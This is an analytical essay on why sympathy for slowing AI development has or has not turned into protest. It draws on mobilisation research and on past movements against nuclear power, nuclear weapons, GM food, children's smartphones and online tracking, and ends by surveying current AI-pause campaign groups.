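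The main criticism of the theory is that it treats discontent as a constant and so neglects how it arises. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Patterns of Mobilisation*, raise this objection in a study of the marches against the Iraq war on 15 February 2003. Researchers in eight countries asked marchers whether they belonged to any of the organisations staging the protest or knew anybody who did. Half had no such tie. In the United States and Britain, the two countries about to go to war, it was 62%. (The figure for Italy was only 27%, but researchers there interviewed people on trains to Rome, who had probably planned the trip with a group.)

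Mass media can perform many of the functions of organisations when people feel strongly enough. Newspapers and broadcasters, more than any organisation, spread the word about the White March in Belgium, the largest demonstration in that country's history. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course page on social movements, describes some of McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as quite useful, which seems fair. Existing organisations still had to choose the date and place of the 2003 marches, but they did not need to enrol the marchers beforehand.

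The war had a start date, and people knew what stopping it would mean. Concern about AI has also had plenty of coverage, yet the marches about it have stayed small, so publicity alone is not enough to bring out large crowds. That may also take a grievance as clear and urgent as an approaching war, or a protest date and place that millions of people have heard about.

### How 74% became 4%

The clearest count of where sympathisers drop out comes from a 1987 study by Klandermans and Oegema of a demonstration in The Hague. The Dutch peace movement held the demonstration in October 1983 to oppose the planned deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Using a small sample of residents of one town, the study separated four steps: sympathising with the movement, being reached by its campaign, wanting to take part, and overcoming any obstacles. The people who complete the first step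 are the movement's mobilisation potential, whether or not they ever act.

The table gives the share of residents left after each step. For illustration, the last column applies the same losses to the 64% of American adults who told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI is developing too fast.

| Step | Dutch residents | Share kept from the step before | Illustration: American adults |
|---|---|---|---|
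| Sympathised | 74% | | 64% (173 million) |
| Were reached | about 59% | 80% | 51% (138 million) |
| Intended to go | about 10% | 17% | 9% (23 million) |
| Went | 4% | 40% | 3.5% (9 million) |

The sample was small, but its last figure is consistent with the turnout. About 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague, nearly 4% of the Dutch population of about 14 million.

Nine million Americans are unlikely to march about AI. The Dutch movement had spent years working through churches and political parties, the missiles were a leading national issue, and most people in the country could travel to The Hague and back in a day. The comparison is more useful for finding where American sympathisers drop out.

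Of the Dutch sympathisers whom the campaign reached, about 7% (4 out of 59) went to the protest. If Americans behaved the same way, reaching only about 6,000 sympathisers would produce a protest of 400 people, the number who protested in San Francisco in July 2026. The campaigners' biggest problem would then be that almost nobody hears from them. But news organisations covered the protest, so many more than 6,000 people may have known about such protests. In that case, most sympathisers heard and did not care to go, as sceptics would expect. Surveys could help decide between these explanations by asking people whether they have heard of any protest about AI and whether anybody has asked them to join one.

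How people hear about a protest also affects whether they join. Walgrave and Klandermans report that everyone who took part in the Dutch protest had been reached by the campaign. Leaflets, posters and other formal methods reached more people than personal contacts did, but knowing somebody who planned to go did far more to make people want to go. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, studied more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations to find out who recruits others. The most active recruiters were strongly committed to the cause and had friends and relatives who were open to taking part. An advertising campaign could therefore reach millions more people but gain few marchers.

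The largest loss in the Netherlands came among people who sympathised and had heard about the demonstration but did not intend to go. They made up about half of all residents. According to *Micromobilization*, people who went had to know others who were going and believe that the demonstration would push the Dutch government to oppose the nuclear arms race, even if they doubted it would stop the missiles. An AI protest that demands a worldwide halt could fail to draw even people who would like one, because they doubt it would have any effect, unless its organisers can name a smaller result that a good turnout would bring.

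People who intend to act are more likely to follow through when the action takes less effort. In a later campaign, the Dutch movement asked people to sign a petition against the missiles. Of those who at first intended to sign, 18.2% changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest did not sign. That leaves about 70% who signed, compared with 40% of intending marchers who marched. People with little support for signing among those around them were more likely to change their minds, so even signing depended partly on friends and neighbours.

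A criticism of this scheme is that its steps don't always come in that order. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women who had become activists. Only 8 had joined on their own initiative, and friends, relatives or partners had recruited the others. Many of the women said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of these the change came after they met people in the movement. A movement can therefore grow by recruiting people who don't yet agree with it, and doesn't need a majority in the polls first.

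The number of sympathisers can also shrink during a campaign. According to a summary of a project on the Dutch petition campaign against missile deployment, listed in the research grant database Grantome, support for a popular cause may decline once the issue becomes politicised. Activists cannot control public opinion, and political parties do much to define what an issue is about. The apparent fall in Republican concern about the pace of AI may be an example. The Dutch campaign got millions of citizens to send postcards to their government, which approved the deployment anyway.

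### Waiting for others to move

People are more willing to protest when they know others who will, so a crowd's size can depend on who moves first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

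If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report one as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then:

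r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The crowd stops growing when r = F(r), that is, when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Granovetter modelled thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people. As the thresholds become more spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold hasn't changed.

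Chance also affects how many people join in. Suppose that thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99, with 1% of residents at each, and that crowds of 100 gather there at random. By Granovetter's calculation, 37% of the crowds contain nobody who will start a riot, and another 14% contain one person who will start and nobody who will follow. More than half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none. A few small marches against fast AI are thus poor evidence that most people don't care, and equally poor evidence that a movement is about to take off, because in the model a crowd can stay small for good. When Granovetter added friendships, so that people gave more weight to what their friends did, the riot of 100 usually collapsed to a single rioter, whereas the riot that had stopped at one rarely grew beyond five or ten.

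This model became a popular way to explain the Arab uprisings of 2011, a use that Slee (2012) criticises in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. A serious weakness is that nobody can see a person's threshold until that person acts, so whatever happens, someone can afterwards find a set of thresholds that would have produced it. The simple version also assumes that everyone can see everyone else, and it leaves out organisers, who lower people's thresholds by arranging coaches or promising that friends will be there. Granovetter acknowledged that his models take people's preferences as given.

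### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran added that people may conceal what they think, and *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Under communist governments, many people who disliked the system praised it in public because criticism was dangerous. Each person's silence made the government look popular and encouraged others to stay silent. Once a few people protested and got away with it, others became willing to show their real opinions, and the government's apparent support disappeared within weeks. Kuran cited a survey taken a few months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it.

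A critic can reply that, after a revolution, it is hard to tell who had hidden their opposition and who changed their minds when the government began to fall. People also have reasons to tell an interviewer that they had never supported the old government.

Kuran's theory fits public opinion on AI badly. Americans run no risk by saying that AI is moving too fast, and about two-thirds say so to pollsters. The theory fits better among people who have something to lose by speaking. An employee of an AI company who thinks development should stop may fear for her job and friendships, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone may fear ridicule. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, still employed there, publicly agreed, they made it a little easier for colleagues to speak out. That could matter a great deal inside the companies, but it would not reveal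 a hidden majority among the public, because the majority already states its view openly.

### What people think others think

People can also misjudge public opinion when nobody is lying. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. Campaigners mean this when they say that the majority against fast AI development lacks common knowledge.

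The best American measurements of this misperception concern climate policy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed about 6,000 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022). They asked what share of the country supported measures such as a carbon tax and a requirement for fully renewable electricity. The average guess was between 37% and 43%, but actual support was between 66% and 80%. People in every state and every group they examined, including supporters of the policies, underestimated it.

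Some of that gap may arise because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, and so underestimate large majorities. But this alone would not take the average below 50%, so most Americans do seem to have believed that a popular position was a minority one.

No pollster seems to have published a survey of what Americans think other Americans believe about the pace of AI, so the campaigners' claim about common knowledge is untested. One extra poll question would test it: "Out of every 100 Americans, how many do you think would say that AI is developing too fast?" Publicising the polls would tell people something important if the average guess were near 40, but would tell most of them nothing new if it were near 64.

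The tendency to underestimate how many others share a worry may be weaker for AI than for climate. Climate policy has divided the parties for decades, and its supporters often hear from loud opponents. Hardly anybody except people in or near the industry publicly argues that AI is developing too slowly, and newspapers have often reported that a majority opposes its present speed. But people may take the popularity of chatbots as a sign that everyone else is content.

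It is also unclear whether correcting people's mistaken beliefs about others makes them act, because two experiments point in opposite directions. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Peter Andre and colleagues found that Americans who were told how many of their fellow citizens try to fight global warming gave more to a climate charity than those who were not told. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong to guess how many other students would join an annual pro-democracy march, then told some of them what the others planned. Students who learned that more would march than they had guessed became less likely to go themselves.

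The Hong Kong students seem to have behaved as Olson would expect, leaving the march to others once they knew it would be well attended. Klandermans describes the opposite pattern, in which people who expect a low turnout stay at home and so keep turnout low. Both could be right, for protests of different sizes. An established march of tens of thousands doesn't depend on any one student, while a protest of 400 looks futile until it grows. Protests about the pace of AI are still small, so discouragement is probably the bigger problem for them. Campaigners could check by inviting two random groups of sympathisers to the same protest, telling only one group about the polls, and comparing how many from each group come.

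## How have earlier worries about technology turned into movements?

Some small protests about technology have grown into large movements. Over the past fifty years, campaigners have organised against nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons, genetically modified food and smartphones for young children, and most got at least part of what they wanted. Large majorities have also reported worrying about online privacy for decades, but they have not built a mass movement. Comparing this case with the successful campaigns helps show which of the campaigns' shared features might explain their success.

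Many accounts of movements begin with a trigger event, a sudden public event that turns a general worry into action. Edward Walsh, a sociologist who helped survey residents near Three Mile Island, wrote of "suddenly imposed grievances" after studying the 1979 accident there. If trigger events explain movements, campaigners who share a worry with most of the public mainly have to wait for such an event.

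### Nuclear power at Wyhl and Three Mile Island

On 18 February 1975, about 300 people walked on to a building site near Wyhl, a village in south-western Germany, and stopped work on a nuclear power station. Most were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, according to Stephen Milder's article for the Environment & Society Portal. They feared for their vineyards and their health, and resented officials for limiting public debate.

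The protesters were responding to the start of construction, not to an accident. But people along that stretch of the Rhine had been protesting for four years, in France and Switzerland as well as Germany. They had already occupied a Swiss reactor site for a week, and since September 1974 they had been occupying the site of a planned lead factory in France. Scientists from nearby Freiburg helped them with the technical arguments.

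The authorities suspended the building licence for the Wyhl power station in March 1975, and a court banned construction two years later. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the court cited a design flaw, not public opposition. The power station was never built. Visitors from across western Europe came to see the occupied site and tried to copy the occupation, but occupations at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany turned into battles with the police. Milder argues that the visitors had copied the occupation without the years of alliance-building behind it, and that the police had also learned from Wyhl.

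In the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, most Americans told pollsters that they wanted more nuclear power stations. Walsh found that protest around the plant rose steeply after the accident, and Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, compared four protest organisations that local people formed in response.

Even so, the accident did not create the American movement. The Clamshell Alliance, a New England protest group, had become nationally known in 1977, when police held its members for two weeks after they tried to occupy the Seabrook nuclear plant, according to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986). A march in Washington two months after the accident drew an estimated 150,000 people, according to Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement versus Reagan*, which seems to misdate the march by a year. Walsh himself thought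 that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available", as quoted in *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985).

The accident brought stricter regulation, but the effect of the protests is hard to judge. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The local groups wanted the plant to stay closed, but its undamaged reactor restarted in 1985.

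### Chernobyl as a test of trigger events

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is a better test, because its fallout reached several countries at once. Western Europeans could not see or feel the radiation and learned of it from the news. Fallout varied so much from place to place that no country could be sure in the first weeks how badly it was affected. If a trigger event were enough to start a movement, neighbouring countries should have reacted in much the same way.

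In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) counted the protests that one national newspaper reported in each of four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France the number of protests rose slightly but the number of protesters did not, and in the Netherlands the few rallies drew only dozens of people.

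The differences reflect what was already happening in each country. West Germans were campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. State and local governments contradicted the federal government's reassurances by closing playgrounds and banning the sale of fresh vegetables. In France every major party supported nuclear power, and the authorities claimed, with little challenge, that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border. With an election approaching, the Dutch government quickly postponed its decision on new power stations, which left protesters without a target.

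Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion with how much nuclear power governments built. In the table, the lead is the share of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the share who found it worthwhile. The last column gives nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 as a percentage of the share planned in 1974.

| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Share of the 1974 plan achieved by 1988 |
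|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 points | 6 points | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland (referendums of 1979 and 1990) | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |

The countries with the most opponents of nuclear power in 1978 did not build the least, as they would have if governments had followed public opinion. Across the eight countries, the correlation between opponents' lead in 1978 and the share of the plan achieved is +0.28, which is weak and in the wrong direction. For the 1987 lead it is −0.81, which is strong. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion mostly followed events. People came to accept reactors in countries that went on building them, and in countries that stopped, people took this as a sign that something was wrong with nuclear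 power.

Eight countries are too few to settle the matter, and Italy does not fit the theory well. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, after Chernobyl, and the government closed its plants as a result, so opinion probably changed first there. But the general point still matters for anyone who treats a poll majority as a future movement, because a majority can result from a movement's earlier victories and can shrink if the technology goes ahead anyway.

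The level of opposition was also a poor predictor of protest turnout. From 1975 to 1989, anti-nuclear protests drew about 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in West Germany, 24,000 in Switzerland, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France, although of the four countries the Netherlands had the largest share of opponents in both polls. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that partial success draws the most protesters, because it shows that protest works and still leaves something to fight for.

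*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the accident to predict how Americans would react if AI visibly caused serious but not catastrophic damage. It recommends that people who want to influence AI policy prepare the media beforehand. The break-ins of July 2026 were roughly this kind of event, although they did far less harm than a reactor meltdown might have. They did not visibly raise the share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast. The Dutch and French reactions to Chernobyl suggest that this is the likely result where no large campaign is already under way.

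### The nuclear weapons freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze made a short demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and it had overwhelming support in the polls. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed it in December 1979 to peace groups that had been asking the United States to stop on its own. She told them that most Americans would agree if both sides had to stop, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

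The idea dated back to at least 1970. That year the Senate passed a resolution asking the president to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both halt new strategic weapons, according to a 1985 National Academies study. No mass movement followed, but by 1980 a network of peace groups and churches was ready to promote the idea. The campaign also grew as President Ronald Reagan cut social programmes, raised military spending and talked about the possibility of a limited nuclear war in Europe. No single event set it off. The film *The Day After*, Tristan Harris's favourite precedent, came out in November 1983, after the campaign's largest demonstration and its main election victories.

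The nuclear freeze campaign first tested its support in local votes. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze supported it, and in March 1982 so did 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn ten states and dozens of cities and counties, with about a third of American voters, voted on the freeze, and it won in nine of the states. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982.

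These polls were taken after the campaign began, so they cannot show how many people would have supported a freeze in 1979. Large majority support for a freeze also did not mean that people saw the movement as their own. In a poll that Time reported after the November 1982 votes, 32% of Americans saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive, while 54% thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before.

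Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. The two governments never negotiated a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. The movement was fading by the time Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against a Democratic Party that had adopted the proposal.

Wittner argues that the freeze campaign succeeded anyway, because it pushed Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, soon after senators introduced the resolution, Reagan began repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said that the administration had seen the freeze as a serious threat to its weapons programme and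 its chances in the 1984 election.

Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The arms build-up continued throughout, and the campaign had lost its force before the election. Reagan had belonged to a group that called in 1945 for the abolition of atomic weapons, so he may have been returning to an old hope. The White House responded to the movement by trying to split its coalition, using abortion and school prayer to appeal to the freeze's religious supporters.

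Both can be partly right. The campaign probably changed what Reagan said in public and made negotiations more urgent for him, but the treaties also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. A participant in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an online discussion of whether AI protests can work, estimated the influence of protest at 20% to 40% for Reagan's change of direction and 5% to 15% for the treaties that followed. These figures are guesses, but it seems reasonable to rate the influence on the treaties lower.

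Protest can also have unexpected effects. In 1981, facing large demonstrations in western Europe, Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up their medium-range missiles. According to the History News Network, officials had designed the offer so that the Soviets would refuse it. Six years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that did much the same.

The nuclear freeze campaign was linked to the earlier campaign against nuclear power. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes the New York rally as the high point of a movement that began by opposing nuclear power stations and moved on to weapons. The two campaigns are therefore not fully independent evidence of how movements start.

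### Genetically modified food in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) food won more than the freeze campaign did, with far smaller protests. Scientists alter the genes of GM crops, for instance to make the plants resist insects. In 1996, when these crops first arrived in Europe, majorities opposed GM food in only 5 of the 16 countries in the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. By 1999 majorities opposed it in 11, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). Average opposition across the countries rose from 40% to about 54%, and opposition in France rose from 46% to 65%.

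The events that triggered European opposition to GM food had little to do with GM food itself. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease could probably infect people, which made Europeans distrust official assurances about food. In February 1997 scientists introduced Dolly, the cloned sheep. Activists had been criticising genetic engineering since the 1970s and 1980s, when the public barely knew of it, so groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth already had arguments and international contacts.

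Supermarkets were one of two places where opponents of GM food could apply pressure. A few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed on quality. When the British chain Iceland announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own products, nearly every other large chain followed. Food processors then had fewer buyers for GM ingredients, so farmers, including some outside the EU, stopped planting GM crops because they feared they couldn't sell them. Seed companies cut back in turn. Retailers could easily refuse GM ingredients because suppliers of ordinary ones were available and few shoppers saw any benefit in the GM version.

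Activists also worked through the EU's approval system, in which national governments could object to each new genetically modified (GM) crop. They gave scientific objections to sympathetic governments, including those of Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and there were so many objections that approvals stopped in 1998. France and Britain had supported the technology but changed their positions as their voters turned against it. The moratorium lasted until 2004, and European farmers have grown very little GM food since.

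*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) found that a similar movement in the United States had a negligible effect, while the British one effectively closed the market there. American opinion was more favourable at first, but by 2002 a majority of Americans disliked GM food too. Pew Research Center's *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods* reports that 55% of Americans called scientifically altering fruits and vegetables a bad thing, compared with 74% in Italy, 81% in Germany and 89% in France. The question gave an argument for each side, so it was a fairly demanding test. Meanwhile, *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that more than half of the American soybean crop was already genetically modified by about 2000.

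Weaker public opposition seems to be only part of the reason the American movement against GM food was less successful than the European one. In the United States, food processing was concentrated but retailing was not, so supermarkets had less power over their suppliers. American regulators also judged each product by its own safety, whereas the EU treated genetic engineering itself as a reason for extra checks. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the industry's structure a primary reason for the European movement's success. American activists did win where a few big buyers worried about how customers would react, as when restaurant chains made farmers wary of growing GM potatoes.

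Gaskell and colleagues (2000), in *Biotechnology and the European public*, found that Europeans still supported medical uses of genetic engineering while opposition to GM food rose. An objection to one product can therefore change policy even when people do not object to the technology behind it. *Consumer Activism, EU Institutions and Global Markets* attributes the policy change to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it a rare achievement in EU policymaking, which is a reason not to treat it as a model.

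*Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay, treats the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops as a partial model for protests about AI. Its most useful finding is that no GM protest of the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people, so a small turnout does not doom a campaign. The main difference, according to the essay, is that European activists had allies in government, while campaigners for an AI pause had almost none. A European country could also refuse GM crops without worrying that a rival would gain military power from them, and shoppers gave up little by avoiding them.

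Part of the essay's optimism is out of date. It argued that AI companies were lobbying less than the biotechnology industry once did. That industry spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. In 2026 the two AI-funded networks spent about $117 million on the midterm elections alone, though more than half of it went to the side that wants stricter rules.

### Smartphones and children

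The newest of these movements began in February 2024, when Daisy Greenwell, a British journalist, wrote on Instagram that she did not want to give her eight-year-old daughter a smartphone but felt trapped because classmates were starting to get theirs. A WhatsApp group that she and a friend set up reached its limit of 1,023 members within a day, according to *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026). Within a few weeks, 60,000 parents had joined similar local groups, as SBS reported in *How a parents' WhatsApp group sparked a revolt for a phone-free childhood*.

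The speed suggests that many parents already had the same worry. British searches for a "safe phone" had started to rise a year earlier, and Spanish parents had already formed a similar movement. Parents also had a reason to act together, because a family that refuses a phone alone may isolate its child. If ten families in the same class refuse together, their children still have each other.

In September 2024 Greenwell and her husband, Joe Ryrie, launched the Parent Pact, a pledge not to give a child a smartphone before age 14 or social media before 16. Parents can see how many others in their child's school year have signed. At Cunningham Hill, a junior school in St Albans, the share of children in the final year with a smartphone fell from 75% to 12% in a year.

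By early 2026 more than 165,000 parents at over 15,600 schools had signed, an average of about 11 per school. Veramendi found only 329 state primary schools in England where at least a fifth of families had joined, compared with roughly 12,000 where fewer than 5% had. Success depended mostly on whether a school had a motivated parent to lead the effort. Many attempts failed, and some stalled when other parents felt judged.

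The pledge may have done some good where enough families signed it. Veramendi compared schools with high sign-up to similar schools with little, and found that recorded social, emotional and mental health needs fell by about 8%. The estimate is uncertain because parents who organise such a pledge may differ in other ways that help their children, though he found no similar fall in conditions that phones should not affect.

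The founders had useful experience that most parents lack, since Greenwell had spent ten years at The Times and Ryrie ran a branding studio. They had no funding until a philanthropist offered them a £20,000 grant, according to a profile on the Armenian news site mitk.am (2026). In December 2025 the British government was still distancing itself from Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. A month later, facing a possible rebellion by its own MPs and a defeat in the House of Lords, it announced a consultation on a minimum age. On 15 June 2026 it announced its own ban (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s*, 2026). More than a dozen of the campaign's regional leaders had seats at the prime minister's announcement, while child-safety charities that had doubted the idea were not invited.

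Mondaq's *UK Government Announces Social Media Ban For Under-16s* (2026) reports that, according to the government, nine in ten parents who answered its consultation supported a ban, but people who reply to consultations are not a random sample. The opposition was also large. A petition on the UK Parliament's website against the ban collected 217,682 signatures, more than the Parent Pact had at the start of the year.

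The ban should take effect by spring 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will work. LBC's *Young people call on Burnham to rethink social media ban* cites a study suggesting that more than 80% of Australian under-16s were still using social media three months after Australia's ban began. A law that many people evade is a weaker result than the one at Cunningham Hill, where the families themselves refused.

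### Online privacy, a worry without a mass movement

Worry about privacy is older than the web and about as common as worry about AI. In 1990 the pollster Louis Harris found that 79% of Americans were concerned about threats to their personal privacy. In 2019 Pew found that the same share were concerned about how companies used the data they collected, and 81% felt they had little or no control over it.

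Privacy campaigners had trigger events as well. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were collecting data on a huge scale, and a protest in Washington that October drew a few thousand people. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users. Facebook later put the number affected at up to 87 million. Many people vowed to leave Facebook, but its monthly users rose from 2.13 billion to 2.32 billion that year. Organised groups already existed, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group founded in 1990.

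Privacy campaigners seem to have lacked both a single demand and a place where refusing would have had an effect. A person who wants privacy has to refuse thousands of websites one at a time, often by giving up the service. When Apple made refusing easy in April 2021, by requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, most users refused.

An earlier German campaign supports this explanation. In 1983, hundreds of local groups in West Germany prepared to boycott a national census. The Constitutional Court suspended the census, and in December it ruled that people have a right to decide how others use their personal data. The campaign was about the state rather than the internet, but it had a short demand and a form that each household could refuse to fill in.

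New privacy laws passed without a mass movement. The EU adopted strict rules on personal data in 2016. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a campaign that collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a privacy law before California's voters, and the legislature passed its own so that he would withdraw the proposal. A majority's wishes can therefore become law with very little mobilisation, although people with money or office then decide what the law contains.

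### What the cases have in common

| Case | Majority beforehand? | Trigger event | Groups already in place? | Where a refusal could take effect | Short demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyhl, 1975 | Unclear | Start of construction | Yes | Building site, courts | No reactor here |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Accident | Mostly outside the area | Regulators | Keep the plant closed |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | By 1982 | No single event | Yes | Local votes, none binding on the president | Both sides stop |
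| GM food in Europe, 1996–99 | In 5 of 16 countries | Mad cow disease | Yes | Supermarkets, national governments | Keep it off the shelves |
| Smartphones, from 2024 | Probably | One Instagram post | Few | Families in the same school year | No smartphone before 14 |
| Online privacy | Yes | Snowden, Cambridge Analytica | Yes | Almost nowhere before 2021 | None that people shared |

Having a majority beforehand does not separate the worries about technology that became movements from those that did not. Majorities worried about privacy for decades, and most Americans opposed GM food from at least 2002, but neither worry led to a mass movement. Americans formed groups around Three Mile Island even though the country had recently wanted more reactors. The majority against fast AI development that campaigners point to may therefore help them, but other movements formed without one.

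Trigger events and existing groups also do not distinguish the worries that became movements from those that did not, since privacy campaigners had both. The most promising difference is whether people had somewhere their refusal could take effect and a demand short enough for everyone to refuse the same thing. But this seems to explain a movement's results better than it explains turnout. The nuclear freeze campaign brought nearly a million people to New York but had nowhere to make their refusal binding, while opponents of GM food drew small crowds and changed what people in Europe eat.

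Five worries are very weak evidence for any of this. Each cell in the table is a judgement made with the outcome already known, and somebody who expected a different pattern could fill in some of them differently. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of those. The cases also influenced one another, as the freeze and the campaign against nuclear power did.

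Choosing cases because they became famous also makes it hard to tell whether having groups already in place helps a worry become a movement. Suppose that 100 technologies have worried the public, that 10 of these worries became movements, and that all 10 had groups already in place. If 80 of the other 90 also had groups, a worry with groups would have a 10 in 90 chance of becoming a movement, or 11%, barely above the 10% for all worries. If only 9 of the other 90 had them, the chance would be 10 in 19, or 53%. Histories of movements cover the 10 but contain very little about the 90, and a single contrast case adds only one of those.

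A researcher could do better by starting from old polls. She would list every technology that worried a majority in, say, 1990, and record which worries had organised groups, a short demand and a place where people could refuse the technology. After that, she would look up which worries became movements.

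## How organised is the opposition to fast AI development today?

Anyone who wants AI development slowed can already join a group that campaigns for it, but these groups are young and small. The larger and richer organisations that share some of their concerns mostly campaign for other things.

### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the oldest of the groups, in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the March 2023 pause letter inspired the group's name, and that the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has become the group's largest single funder. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt advanced AI development and uses only legal methods.

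PauseAI has operated on very little money. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years while working in more than 15 countries, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. That is about $200,000 a year, or some $13,000 per country each year. They wrote in mid-2026 that the money would run out in October, though Fournes added in a comment that a significant donation should make it last longer. The British branch told donors on its Manifund page, *Core funding for PauseAI UK*, that it had about three months of money left at minimal spending.

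PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, her appeal for 2025 funding, Elmore put its salaries at $260,000 a year, more than the rest of PauseAI spent in an average year. A supporter commenting on Transformer's account of the February 2026 march in London counted 35 local groups in the United States.

Pull the Plug, a British group, has about 300 members, most of them aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to an October 2026 Guardian article that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted. Despite its name, the group says on its *About Us* page that it is not against AI. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people advised by experts would make binding decisions about AI. An assembly could in principle vote for faster development,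 so joining Pull the Plug does not necessarily mean opposing the current pace.

ControlAI focuses on briefing legislators and drafting proposals, and Fournes says its budget is about ten times PauseAI's. The newest national group in the United States is Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched in August 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

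| Group | Started | Main demand | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | A treaty to pause advanced AI | Marches, leaflets, letters to legislators |
| Stop AI | 2024 | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Civil disobedience at company offices |
| Pull the Plug | Winter 2025–26 | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, disrupting industry events |
| Supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 33 principles, including human control and criminal liability for some AI executives | Joint statements, advertising |
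| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | A freeze while Congress writes rules | Walkouts and rallies |

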